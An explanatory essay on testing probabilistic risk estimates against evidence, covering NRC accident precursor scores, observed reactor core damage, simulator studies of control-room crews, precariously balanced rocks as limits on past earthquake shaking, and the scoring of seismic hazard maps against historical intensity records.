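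Suppose an invented plant loses the grid and one of its two diesels fails to start. The core is then damaged only if the other diesel is unavailable (probability 0.03), the steam-driven pump fails (0.03) and the crew does not restore power in time (0.1). The conditional core damage probability is

0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.00009,

or about 1 in 11,000. But if there is a 10% chance that whatever stopped the first diesel would stop the second as well, the score rises more than fourfold, to about 1 in 2,600. The event is real, but its score depends on a judgment about common causes.

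Inspectors sometimes find that a component had been broken for months but was never needed during that time. Analysts then multiply the resulting increase in yearly core damage frequency by how long the fault lasted. For example, if a failed diesel generator raises the frequency from 2 to 6 in 100,000 per year for three months, the result is 1 in 100,000.

### The first precursor study and its critics

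Analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Science Applications Inc. carried out the first precursor study, which the NRC published in 1982. They reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. The most serious were the Browns Ferry fire, the Three Mile Island accident and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, where a dropped light bulb caused a short circuit that cut power to many control room instruments.

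They used the scores to estimate a severe core damage rate of between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of the core melt rate.

INPO reviewed the study for the industry and concluded that its estimate was about 30 times too high. The reviewers objected that the analysts had applied generic event trees to plants with different equipment and had given operators too little credit for using other systems to recover. Dividing the estimate by 30 gives a rate between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 6,700, which is again close to the Reactor Safety Study's estimate.

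The objections were reasonable, since a score's accuracy depends on the model of the particular plant. But US reactors had run for only about 430 reactor-years in that period, and one core had partly melted. At INPO's implied rates, the chance of at least one such accident was between 2% and 6%. The accident record therefore fits the Oak Ridge figure somewhat better.

The dispute also made some people doubt the scoring itself. Myer Bender, an adviser to the NRC, said in 1983 that so much subjective judgment went into the probabilities that the results "cannot be trusted for absolute risk measurement" (quoted in Lochbaum 2000, *Failing the Grade*, a critique for the Union of Concerned Scientists). The factor of 30 between two readings of the same events is good evidence for his view. But both sides could examine the same events and see where they disagreed, which is harder with an accident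 sequence that nobody has observed.

### Recent precursors

Plants now report far fewer events. According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), NRC analysts reviewed 165 reports in 2024, screened out 141 and examined the other 24, nine of which were precursors. An inspection finding added a tenth. The total for 2015–2024 was 74 precursors, the lowest for any ten-year period since the program began.

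The count depends partly on the threshold. A broken component counts if it added at least one in a million to the probability of core damage. For an event that disturbs the plant, such as a loss of grid power, the threshold can be higher and depends on the plant. In March 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana scored 6 in a million but did not count, because the threshold there was 18 in a million. A loss of grid power at South Texas that July counted with a score of 4 in a million, because that plant's threshold was lower.

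Adding up the scores measures the risk better than counting precursors. Two losses of grid power made up about 65% of the decade's total, and the other 72 precursors accounted for the rest. Hunter found no significant trend in the total risk and took the flat or falling precursor rates as a sign that oversight was working. These findings are weak evidence about the most serious events, because two in a decade are compatible with a long-run average between about 0.4 and 6 per decade.

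Sixteen precursors from 2022 to 2024 involved diesel generators, matching the worst three-year period in the program's history. The ten-year trend is not statistically significant, but the latest industry-average failure rates use data only through 2020, so they cannot show whether diesels have since become less reliable. Idaho National Laboratory's *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases* lists an update planned for around 2026, with data through 2025.

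### Predicted and observed core damage

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents have destroyed or badly damaged the cores of large reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so the total is five cores.

| Assumed core damage rate per reactor-year | Expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
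|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.4 | 0.8% | 0.006% |

The Reactor Safety Study's rate of 1 in 20,000 looks low but possible if we count accidents, and almost impossible if we count cores. However, the last column treats each core as an independent event, even though a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Five cores in 20,000 reactor-years gives a fair estimate of the average rate, about 1 in 4,000, but this estimate is no more certain than one based on three events.

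People also disagree about which accidents to count. After Fukushima, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, counted about a dozen reactors with melted or damaged fuel, including early experimental reactors and gas-cooled reactors in which only a few fuel channels melted. A dozen in 20,000 reactor-years is about one per 1,700 reactor-years. Many of these events were much smaller than the accidents that analysts try to predict with modern PRAs, and some of the reactors had little in common with today's.

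Defenders of the low estimates would rather leave accidents out. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design with no Western-style containment, so it is fair to exclude it from an estimate for Western reactors if the operating years of similar reactors are excluded too. Fukushima is harder to exclude. Many published estimates cover only failures that start inside the plant, so an accident caused by a tsunami doesn't contradict them, but it does show that they leave out part of the risk. Accidents whose causes engineers have since fixed should also stay in the record, because the next accident may have a cause that nobody has fixed yet, as Fukushima did in 2011.

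Counting accidents narrowly also leaves little data for testing risk estimates. The United States has had one core melt in a large commercial reactor in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, which is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 97,000 to 1 in 1,050 per reactor-year. Almost every disputed estimate lies in that range. A better test would add up the yearly predictions for every reactor in the world, including the risk from floods and earthquakes, but many plants never had such a prediction.

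### Control-room crews in a simulator

Operators' mistakes are harder to count than pump failures, because crews rarely face a serious accident. Analysts therefore use human reliability analysis (HRA) methods, which estimate the chance of an error from conditions such as time pressure, training and instrument quality. The International HRA Empirical Study tested these methods using the full control-room simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Its organisers published the results between 2009 and 2014.

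Fourteen crews of licensed operators each faced two versions of an accident in which a tube breaks in a steam generator and reactor coolant leaks out. In the harder version, a steam line broke first, and the radiation alarms that normally reveal a broken tube did not work. Without seeing the crews' results, more than a dozen teams of analysts, using about as many methods, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each task and why.

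In the basic version, one of 14 crews failed to isolate the damaged steam generator in time. In the harder version, seven did. Later in that version, a relief valve leaked. The control panel wrongly showed the valve as closed for seven crews, and all seven failed to stop the leak within the time allowed. The other seven crews had a correct indicator and all succeeded.

The teams' predicted failure probabilities for the same task could differ by a factor of ten or more, and no method was consistently best. Some teams were much too optimistic about the hardest tasks. In a follow-up at an American plant's simulator, the organisers gave each method to more than one team. Teams using the same method still disagreed, so part of the variation came from the analysts rather than the methods.

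The simulator is a good test of whether analysts can tell hard tasks from easy ones, but it cannot check very small probabilities. The two NUREG-1150 estimates of the probability of failing to inject boron in time were 0.02 and 0.0001. All fourteen crews would succeed about 75% of the time if the higher estimate were correct, and nearly always if the lower one were. To show that the probability was below 0.0001, the organisers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

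Critics think PRAs assume too few human errors. Lochbaum cites researchers at an Idaho laboratory who examined 20 operating events at nuclear plants. PRAs attributed 5–8% of the risk to human performance, but in these events it contributed over 90% on average. The figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers looked at events in which something had already gone wrong, where human error is likely to be more common than across all the sequences a PRA covers. Their more telling finding was that the PRAs left out most of the kinds of error that mattered, such as maintenance mistakes that stay hidden until the equipment is needed.

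Lochbaum also describes an analysis of the spent fuel pool at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which assumed that workers would start restoring cooling as soon as the water reached 125°F. Engineers pointed out that the workers had no instruments to measure the temperature. The NRC kept the assumption, which Lochbaum says lowered the calculated probability by at least a factor of ten.

### Accurate parts and missing paths

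Even perfectly accurate failure rates would not show that a PRA includes every path to an accident. Design errors are a common gap. For example, a pump that starts reliably in tests may still be too small for the emergency it was meant for. Plants reported 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994. When the NRC's chairman asked about them in 1999, its head of research said PRAs did not deal with design failures and called this "a recognized weakness". The NRC accepts in its guidance that the size of an unanalysed contribution to risk is difficult, if not impossible, to estimate.

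The data also don't determine how analysts should combine component failures into a risk estimate for the whole plant. Lochbaum compared the owners' PRAs for Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas, two plants built to the same design. In these PRAs, a flood in the same electrical room was ten times more likely to damage the core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek, and the figures for a small pipe break differed by a factor of 20. These differences came mainly from the owners' methods and assumptions.

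Independence is just as hard to establish, because joint failures are so rare. If 2% of the 136 diesel start failures had also disabled a second diesel, there would be only about three double failures, and their rate would be far less certain than the rate of single ones. Even a good record of double failures comes mostly from ordinary tests and would not cover a flood that reached every diesel at once. When the earthquake cut off the grid at Fukushima Daiichi, the emergency diesels started and ran as designed. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded most of them, along with the electrical equipment that distributed their power.

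## Balanced rocks as evidence of limits on past shaking

An earthquake can damage many parts of a nuclear plant at once, so engineers need to know how hard the ground beneath a plant might shake. Instruments have recorded earthquakes for only about a century, but engineers often need to estimate shaking with a return period of 10,000 years or more. In some landscapes, precariously balanced rocks provide a longer record. These boulders sit loose on pedestals and would topple in a moderate or strong earthquake. If one has stood for thousands of years, the ground beneath it has probably not shaken hard enough to topple it in that time.

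James Brune, a seismologist at the University of Nevada, Reno, began studying balanced rocks in 1991. He had noticed some near Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. Then he heard a talk about desert varnish, a dark coating that shows a rock has been exposed for thousands of years, and remembered that the balanced rocks were covered in it. He and his colleagues describe this in *Gauging Earthquake Hazards with Precariously Balanced Rocks* (American Scientist, 2007).

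### From faults to a hazard curve

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) starts with the faults near a site. Geologists measure each fault's slip rate, which is how fast its two sides move past each other. Where a fault is locked, earthquakes have to make up this movement, so the slip rate limits how often large ones can occur. For each earthquake, a formula called a ground-motion model then predicts a range of possible shaking from the earthquake's size, its distance and the ground at the site.

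Suppose the only fault near a site produces a magnitude 7 earthquake every 200 years on average, and the ground-motion model gives a median peak acceleration of 0.3 g at the site, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Seismologists usually describe the variation around the median with a lognormal distribution. If the standard deviation is 0.6 in natural log units, about 12% of these earthquakes exceed 0.6 g and 1% exceed 1.2 g, which gives yearly rates of about 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 19,000. Repeating this calculation for every level of shaking, and adding the rates from all faults, gives the site's hazard curve.

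The estimated rates of the strongest shaking depend heavily on the assumed variation. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the rate of exceeding 1.2 g falls to about 1 in 72,000. A lognormal distribution also has no upper limit, so the calculated shaking keeps growing as the rate falls. A 1998 analysis for Yucca Mountain gave 3 g at a yearly rate of one in a million and 11 g at one in 100 million. Many seismologists consider such shaking physically impossible, according to *Use of Fragile Geologic Structures as Indicators of Unexceeded Ground Motions* (Baker, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013).

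Experts also disagree about slip rates and ground-motion models. Analysts put the alternatives into a logic tree, a branching diagram in which each alternative has a weight. Every path through the tree produces its own hazard curve, and some trees have more than a million paths. The weighted average of the curves is the mean hazard curve, and their spread represents epistemic uncertainty.

### Fragility, age and the chance of survival

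To test a hazard curve, researchers first need a balanced rock's fragility, which is the probability that it topples at a given level of shaking. Fragility depends on how long each push lasts as well as on peak acceleration. A long push in one direction may topple a boulder that stronger but rapid back-and-forth motion would leave standing. Researchers therefore also use the ratio of peak ground velocity to peak acceleration, which is higher when the pushes last longer.

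Brune's team pushed real boulders with winches and hydraulic pistons, measured how strongly the boulders resisted, and stopped before any fell. The measurements showed where each boulder touched its pedestal. Purvance, Anooshehpoor and Brune (2007) report in *Validation of a Petascale Cyberfacility for Physics-based Seismic Hazard Analysis* that, in tests on a shake table, a platform that reproduces earthquake motion, bumps under a block roughly halved the peak acceleration needed to overturn it.

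Researchers now often use computer simulations to estimate how much shaking would topple a balanced rock. In *Fragility Modeling of Precariously Balanced Rocks*, Chen, Mahalle and colleagues (2026) compared a fast simulation with shake-table tests of a 354 kg boulder under 582 recorded earthquake motions. The simulation predicted toppling about as reliably as a much slower standard method, and friction between the rock and its pedestal affected the result most. But they tuned and evaluated the simulation on the same 582 motions, so its accuracy for other boulders is less certain.

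The second step is to date the rock. Cosmic rays create rare isotopes such as beryllium-10 in exposed surfaces, and the concentration of these isotopes shows how long a surface has been exposed. The aim is to find when the rock reached its present unstable shape. This date, known as the fragility age, may be much later than when the top of the rock first emerged from the soil.

Finally, researchers multiply the yearly rate of each level of shaking in the hazard curve by the probability that the rock topples at that level, and add up the results to get a yearly toppling rate, p. The chance that the rock survives for T years is then about e^(−pT), the same formula that gives the chance of no core melts in a reactor fleet.

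Take a rock that has been fragile for 10,000 years. Model A predicts toppling shaking every 2,000 years on average, and model B every 20,000 years. The rock's chance of survival is e^(−5), or 0.7%, under A and e^(−0.5), or 61%, under B. If the two models seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of A after finding the rock is

0.007 / (0.007 + 0.61) ≈ 1%.

If experts had initially given A a 90% chance, it would still have about a 9% chance. The table adds a third model, C, and a rock that has been fragile for a shorter time.

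| Model | Average time between toppling events | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Chance of surviving 2,500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 years | 0.7% | 29% |
| B | 20,000 years | 61% | 88% |
| C | 200,000 years | 95% | 99% |

The rock is strong evidence against A but hardly distinguishes B from C. A model that predicted no earthquakes at all would pass this test perfectly, so standing rocks can show that a model overestimates the hazard but not that it underestimates it. This matters for safety because engineers who rely on such evidence can only lower their estimates.

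### The first tests in Nevada

In 1999 two seismologists at the University of Nevada, Reno, calculated the hazard at 26 Nevada sites with precarious rocks, using preliminary estimates of the rocks' ages and the ground accelerations needed to topple them. At most of the sites, the rocks were inconsistent with two standard hazard models at more than 95% confidence.

The test did not show which part of the models was wrong. Leaving out earthquakes away from known faults made the calculation fit at most sites, but the two seismologists also proposed other explanations. Small nearby earthquakes might shake the ground too briefly to topple the rocks. The models might also overestimate the random variation in shaking. Ground-motion models pool recordings from many places, and lasting differences between those places cause some of the variation. The standard calculation treated all of the variation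 as random, which inflates the standard deviation and therefore the calculated rate of extreme shaking at any one site.

At Yucca Mountain, Baker and colleagues tested the 1998 hazard curve against another fragile feature, the cavities that gas bubbles left in the volcanic rock when it cooled 12.8 million years ago. None of the cavities shows appreciable earthquake damage. Under the mean hazard curve and one of two estimates of the rock's strength, the chance of shaking damaging them would be 4.5 in a million each year. Their chance of surviving all that time undamaged would then be about 10^-25.

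That figure is less precise than it looks, because it was calculated as if the estimated fragility were exact. But even if the yearly probability of damage were a tenth as large, the cavities' chance of survival would be only 0.3%. Baker and colleagues had to divide every rate in the hazard curve by 19 to raise that chance to 5% with the original fragility.

Five balanced rocks were also inconsistent with the mean curve, at weaker and more frequent levels of shaking. The rocks and the cavities are useful together because researchers estimated their ages and fragilities in different ways. The lowest curves in the logic tree were not clearly inconsistent with the rocks or the cavities, so some of the experts' alternatives may have been about right. But the mean was much too high, and Baker and colleagues think the most likely reason is that ground-motion models in 1998 predicted stronger shaking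 than newer ones do.

### Southern California

Brune (1996), in *Precariously balanced rocks and ground-motion maps for Southern California*, documented more than 50 precarious rocks near Victorville, 30 km from the San Andreas fault. A great earthquake ruptured part of that fault in 1857. If such earthquakes recur every 200 years, a rock that has stood nearby for 10,000 years has been through about 50 of them. According to *American Scientist*, if each earthquake had a 10% chance of toppling the rock, its chance of surviving all 50 would be about 0.5%. For the rock to have a better than even chance of surviving, its chance of toppling in each earthquake must be about 1% or less.

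Early researchers gave each rock a single toppling threshold. *Consistency of Precariously Balanced Rocks with Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates* (Purvance, Brune and colleagues, 2008) instead used toppling probabilities to compare rocks in southern California with calculated hazards. This was a better test, but few researchers then had both fragilities and dates for all the rocks at a site, and many assumed that undated rocks were 10,000 years old. In 2007, Brune's team reported that the rocks were often inconsistent with US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates, which seemed too high near major faults.

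The disagreement continued after the USGS updated its maps in 2008. In *Assumed Background Seismicity as a Partial Explanation for Discrepancies*, Brune, Biasi and colleagues (2010) argued that the maps might include too many earthquakes away from known faults.

A band of balanced rocks between the San Jacinto and Elsinore faults, about 15 km from each, suggested other explanations. Science News' *Shaken but Not Stirred* reported that, according to the researchers, earthquakes on the nearby faults had not exceeded magnitude 7 in recent millennia. However, a standing rock is evidence of a limit on shaking only at its own location, and inferring a limit on magnitude from it requires a correct ground-motion model. Larger earthquakes may have occurred but shaken the ground less than expected.

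*Reconciling Precariously Balanced Rocks (PBRs) with Large Earthquakes* (Grant Ludwig, Brune and colleagues, 2015) examines rocks near both the San Jacinto and San Andreas faults. EARTH Magazine's *Balanced boulders in earthquake country highlight interconnected faults* reports 36 such rocks, all within 10 km of both faults. Grant Ludwig and colleagues could explain the rocks' survival only by treating the two faults as one system, in which large ruptures produced unusually weak shaking at these sites. If they are right, the rocks are evidence about how faults rupture as well as how often.

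A later test with better dates produced a smaller correction. In *Validation of earthquake ground-motion models in southern California, USA*, Rood, Rood and colleagues (2023) tested several ground-motion models against 20 dated rocks. No model was consistent with the survival of all 20 rocks, but the team removed only one model. At a return period of 2,475 years, this lowered the mean estimate of shaking by 2–7% and narrowed the 5th-to-95th percentile range by 10–36%. The revised estimates still conflict with the survival of some rocks because they include models that failed part of the test.

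### Seven rocks near Diablo Canyon

Three years earlier, many of the same researchers had used balanced rocks to test hazard estimates near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Rood, Rood and colleagues, in *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks* (2020), selected seven rocks on two former sea stacks, which are about as far from the main offshore fault as the plant is. They collected 31 samples from surrounding surfaces exposed when neighbouring blocks broke away. The exposure ages ranged from 17,000 to 95,000 years, and the youngest cluster, of six samples, gave a fragility age of 21,000 ± 2,400 years.

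The team then tested every curve from a recent hazard analysis for the plant, adapted to the rocks' location. They used only the most fragile rock, which has an even chance of toppling at a peak acceleration of 0.45 g. They gave zero weight to any curve that implied less than a 5% chance of this rock surviving, and rescaled the other weights to add up to 1.

| Peak acceleration at a 10,000-year return period | Before | After | Reduction |
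|---|---|---|---|
| Mean hazard curve | 1.02 g | 0.74 g | 27% |
| 5th percentile | 0.47 g | 0.44 g | 6% |
| 95th percentile | 1.51 g | 0.97 g | 36% |
| Width of the range | 1.04 g | 0.53 g | 49% |

The 49% reduction in uncertainty came almost entirely from removing high estimates. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because the reduction in the mean ranged from 8% to 51% when the team varied the rock's age and fragility within their estimated errors. In a first comparison, which used the mean curve, the team calculated that the rock was inconsistent with the highest 93% of the weighted curves. If so, nearly all the remaining curves should lie near 0.5 g, but the revised range extends to 0.97 g. That comparison assumes that the curves do not cross, which may explain part of the gap.

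Three of the 11 authors worked for Pacific Gas and Electric, the plant's owner, which benefits from a lower hazard estimate. The journal published the peer reviews and the authors' replies alongside the paper, so readers can judge how well the method stood up to criticism.

### Bayesian updating on the San Andreas fault

The drawback of a fixed cut-off is that it removes a curve that gives the rock a 4.9% chance of survival but keeps one that gives it 5.1% at full weight. Researchers using Bayesian updating instead multiply each curve's weight by the survival probability it predicts, as in the example of models A and B.

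Rood, Stafford and Rood (2024), in *San Andreas fault earthquake hazard model validation using probabilistic analysis*, did this for five rocks at Lovejoy Buttes, 15 km from the San Andreas fault. They used the probability that all five would survive, which differs from the product of the five separate probabilities because the same earthquakes shook all the rocks. At a return period of 10,000 years, the mean estimate of shaking fell by 65% and the 5th-to-95th percentile range narrowed by 72%.

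Such a large change is a reason to doubt the original model, but it doesn't guarantee that the revised one is right, because updating can only shift weight among models already in the logic tree. Suppose a tree contains two equally weighted models, under which the rocks had a 0.01% and a 0.5% chance of survival. Updating gives the second model 98% of the weight, although it also fits the evidence badly. The three authors concluded that seismologists need to re-examine both the earthquakes the San Andreas model assumes and the shaking it predicts from them.

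### Uncertain dates and rocks that used to be sturdier

If the rock in the first example had been fragile for only 2,500 years, model A's probability would fall from 50% to 25% instead of 1%. An error in the fragility age can therefore turn strong evidence into weak evidence. Early dates were often rough. For one Yucca Mountain rock, cosmic-ray isotopes gave an age of about 70,000 years, while desert varnish gave a lower limit of 15,000 years.

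At Diablo Canyon, Rood and colleagues checked the main sources of error in their dates. They used samples from a modern sea stack to estimate how much beryllium-10 a surface may contain before its exposure begins, and subtracted this amount, about 7% of that in the old surfaces. Erosion would change the ages by about 9%, and cosmic rays passing through the blocks before they fell would have a similar effect. These errors are far too small to overturn the result. The rock's fragility was much less certain, with a median toppling acceleration between 0.27 and 0.74 g.

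Even a correct exposure date can be misleading if erosion has gradually undercut the rock, because the rock would have survived strong shaking more easily in the past. Baker and colleagues tried four histories for the same Yucca Mountain rock. In two of them, it emerged from a cliff 200,000 years ago, when toppling it would have taken shaking about 25 times stronger than it would take today, and then weakened gradually. In the other two, it had been as fragile as it is now for either 70,000 or 15,000 years. The two gradual histories gave almost identical limits on the hazard, and the 15,000-year history gave the weakest. For this rock, the time spent near its present shape affected the limits much more than the exact path of erosion did.

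The dating method can also reduce this problem. The rocks near Diablo Canyon became fragile mainly when whole blocks fell away around them, so the age of the youngest neighbouring surface shows when a rock's shape last changed greatly.

### Looking only at the rocks that survived

Geologists study rocks that are still standing, which can mislead them even when every date and fragility estimate is correct. Suppose model A is true and 100 widely separated sites had balanced rocks 10,000 years ago. Each site has a 0.7% chance of avoiding shaking strong enough to topple its rocks, so there is a 49% chance that rocks survive at one or more sites. A geologist who found only one such site would wrongly reject model A. Under model B, about 61 of the 100 sites would still have their rocks. The share of sites with surviving rocks distinguishes the two models much better than any single survivor does,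 but calculating it requires counting the sites where the rocks have fallen.

Baker and colleagues point out that their 5% threshold is not the share of an original population that survived. They add that the discovery of about 100 fragile features at Yucca Mountain makes the 1998 curve even less likely. This only partly answers the objection, because a hundred survivors out of 150 would be much stronger evidence against the curve than a hundred out of 100,000. Features on one mountain also experienced many of the same earthquakes, so they are not independent evidence.

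A better reply is to look at where balanced rocks are missing. Erosion keeps producing new ones, so their absence from suitable outcrops near a fault implies that shaking has toppled them, as *Reconciling Precariously Balanced Rocks (PBRs) with Large Earthquakes* argues. *Precarious Rock Toppling Accelerations in Southern Nevada and the Eastern Mojave* (Brune, 2008) reports that precarious rocks in the Mojave Desert are rare within about 15 km of the San Andreas fault. The least stable ones would topple at about 0.4 g at 15 km from the fault and at about 0.25 g at 30 km. We would expect this pattern if earthquakes had removed the more fragile rocks closer to the fault, but not if the remaining rocks were lucky survivors scattered at random.

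The Diablo Canyon dates provide another check, because if many neighbouring blocks had toppled recently and left only a few standing, some of the surfaces they exposed should be young. None of the 31 samples was younger than about 17,000 years. However, they all came from around rocks that are still standing, so they could miss a block that fell elsewhere on the outcrop.

The most complete test would use every rock in a landscape. *A simple evolutionary model for fragile geologic features* (2022) describes how weathering and other processes shape the mix of stable and unstable rocks, and how an earthquake abruptly removes the rocks below a certain stability. Researchers could then compare the surviving mix with the mix a hazard model predicts. Sturdy rocks and bare outcrops would count as evidence too, but the test would need a credible estimate of how quickly new balanced rocks form.

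### Local ground conditions

Rocks might also survive because the ground beneath them shakes unusually weakly. Stirling, Anooshehpoor and colleagues tested this explanation at two sites in the Mojave Desert in *Assessment of the Site Conditions of Precariously Balanced Rocks* (2002). They recorded 56 earthquakes there and compared the shaking with that at three stations on ordinary rock. The balanced-rock sites slightly amplified the shaking, so local conditions did not explain why the rocks were still standing. The study covered only two sites and small earthquakes, between magnitude 3.5 and 4.8, so the finding is strongest for those sites and for similar hard ground.

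Even when the test is sound, its result may not apply to a nearby city. Evidence from balanced rocks lowered the estimate of shaking with a 10,000-year return period by up to 65% at the rocks' location, but Live Science's *Balanced boulders on San Andreas fault* reported that the ground would probably shake up to 65% less in the "Big One" than official models suggest. Much of Los Angeles stands on soft sediments that amplify shaking, and no one has used a balanced rock to test shaking estimates there. John Anderson, a seismologist at the University of Nevada, Reno, told EARTH Magazine that a rock's conflict with the national hazard map "doesn't mean you should throw out the whole map".

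### Use in official hazard maps

Official maps have made little use of this evidence. A 2010 workshop in Reno aimed to develop recommendations to the USGS on using fragile features in the national maps (Anderson, Brune and colleagues, *Workshop Report*, 2011). Another workshop reviewed the field nearly a decade later. Its overview, *Evaluation of seismic hazard models with fragile geologic features* (2020), described the features as "scarcely utilized" in evaluating hazard models.

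Engineers have gone further at individual sites. At Clyde Dam in New Zealand, they used fragile features for the first time to set the shaking that a major structure must withstand, according to *Workshop on evaluation of seismic hazard models with fragile geologic features* (2022), from the Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC), a research consortium. The rocks near the dam had been unstable for at least 24,000 years and had probably survived two or more earthquakes on a nearby fault. SCEC also reports that balanced rocks have informed the hazard assessment for Diablo Canyon. Balanced rocks are easier to use for one site than for a national map, because researchers can date and measure the rocks beside the structure and do not have to extend the result to places without such rocks.

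The USGS is now trying to bring geological evidence of past shaking into its national model. *Powell Center Working Group on Paleoseismometry Constraints for Seismic Hazard Models* (McPhillips, Singleton and colleagues, 2026) describes a group that is meeting in 2026 and 2027 to compile this evidence and begin using it. Each observation must come with a fragility function, a time interval and estimates of the uncertainty in both. The group is also building a public tool for testing hazard curves against the data.

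The group's evidence includes landslide scars, lake deposits and signs of liquefaction, which happens when shaking makes wet, sandy ground behave like a liquid. These can record past strong shaking, so they may help seismologists detect models that underestimate the hazard, which balanced rocks cannot do.

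## Earthquake hazard maps compared with recorded shaking

Recorded shaking can in principle show that a hazard map's estimates are too low or too high, whereas balanced rocks can only show that they are too high. Written accounts of damage extend the record to centuries before the first instruments, so seismologists can count how many places have shaken harder than the level on a map.

### Counting exceedances

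Many national maps give, for each place, the level that shaking has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years, which corresponds to a return period of 475 years. If the map is right, about a tenth of all sites should exceed their mapped level in 50 years. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, give the general rule. For a map with return period T and a record of t years, the expected share of sites is

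p = 1 − e^(−t/T).

The expected share of sites where shaking exceeds the mapped level, p, rises to 39% after half the return period and 63% after all of it. Researchers compare p with f, the share of sites where shaking did exceed that level. The map overpredicted shaking if f/p is below 1 and underpredicted it if f/p is above 1.

Counting the sites where shaking exceeded the mapped level is a weak test of a hazard map. With 100 independent sites and a 10% chance at each, we expect ten exceedances, but five or fewer occur about 6% of the time even when the map is right. A seismologist who rejects any map with five or fewer exceedances will reject a map whose rates are twice the true ones only about 62% of the time.

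Real sites are not independent, because one earthquake shakes many of them at once. Imagine that the 100 sites lie in ten distant towns, and that the ten sites in each town always shake alike. There are then only ten independent observations. The chance of no exceedances anywhere is 0.9^10, or 35%, compared with 1 in 38,000 for 100 independent sites. More generally, if the average correlation between two sites is ρ, then n sites are worth

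n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 100 sites are worth about nine and a million sites are worth ten. Adding instruments soon stops helping, and only more years of earthquakes will improve the test.

A map can also predict the right number of sites with shaking above the mapped level but put the hazard in the wrong places. If it overestimates the hazard in the north of a country and underestimates it in the south, shaking may still exceed the mapped level at the predicted tenth of sites.

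### The argument after Tohoku

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off Japan's Tohoku coast. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) report in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* that Japan's 2010 national hazard map had given the damaging level of shaking that followed less than a 0.1% chance of occurring in 30 years, which is a return period of at least 30,000 years.

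The mapmakers had divided the trench off Tohoku into segments and assumed that these would not break together, so they expected earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8, but five segments broke at once. The assumption had seemed reasonable because nobody knew of a magnitude 9 earthquake there and, according to a popular theory, such earthquakes happen only where a young tectonic plate sinks quickly beneath another. But magnitude 9 earthquakes occur less than once a decade worldwide, and the theory was based on a few decades of good records. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake had already contradicted it. Geologists had also found traces of a large tsunami that hit the Tohoku area in 869, but the mapmakers had not yet used this evidence.

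Besides the Tohoku earthquake, Stein and colleagues cited those in Wenchuan (2008), Haiti (2010) and Christchurch (2011), which all shook the ground much harder than hazard maps had predicted. They concluded that maps depend heavily on their makers' preconceptions, and called for testing them against simple alternatives, such as a map with the same hazard everywhere. They conceded that Tohoku might have been bad luck, and that a list of large earthquakes is biased against the maps because it leaves out places where little happened.

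Geller observed that the Japanese earthquakes that had killed ten or more people since 1979 struck places with relatively low mapped probabilities, and he thought the map and its methods should be discarded. Stein, Geller and Liu repeated the observation in a 2011 opinion piece. The best-known reply to that piece came from Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?* They objected that the argument confused where earthquakes occur with how often the ground at a given place shakes hard.

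Earthquake deaths depend on buildings, population and tsunamis as well as shaking, so a hazard map doesn't forecast them. Deadly earthquakes in low-hazard areas are also unsurprising if those areas are large. If a tenth of a country has four times as many earthquakes per square kilometre as the rest, about 69% of the country's earthquakes will still strike outside that tenth. Shaking can also exceed a map's levels without the map being wrong. *Empirical assessment of seismic design hazard's exceedance area* (2021) explains that shaking near the epicentre of a moderate or large earthquake should often exceed the levels engineers commonly design for.

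The critics were nevertheless right about Tohoku, where a specific assumption in the map was false. It is harder to show that maps in general fail often. If 300 separate regions each had a true return period of 30,000 years for some level of shaking, one of them would reach it about once a century, and critics would naturally write about that one. Deciding whether such surprises are too common requires counting all the sites, including those without strong shaking. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, still maintained that the method "has never been validated by objective testing".

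### Scores for Japan, California and Italy

Salditch and colleagues, who included Stein, compared hazard maps with historical records of intensity, a scale that describes shaking by its effects on people and buildings. Every map they examined seemed to predict too much shaking, the opposite of what the critics had led people to expect.

| Map and return period | Length of record | Expected share of sites | Observed share | Ratio |
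|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 475 years | 162 years | 29% | 6.4% | 0.22 |
| California, 2,475 years | 162 years | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.10 |
| Japan, 475 years | 510 years | 66% | 27% | 0.41 |
| Japan, 2,475 years | 510 years | 19% | 12.5% | 0.66 |
| Italy (median), 2,500 years | 1,008 years | 33% | 5.6% | 0.17 |

Maps of Nepal and France also scored below 1. The California comparison used 2,687 points, but a few large earthquakes can determine the result at most of them, so it is safer to treat each of the five regions as one observation. If a correct map is equally likely to score above or below 1, all five would fall on the same side about 6% of the time. The size of the gaps between mapped and recorded shaking makes chance an even less likely explanation.

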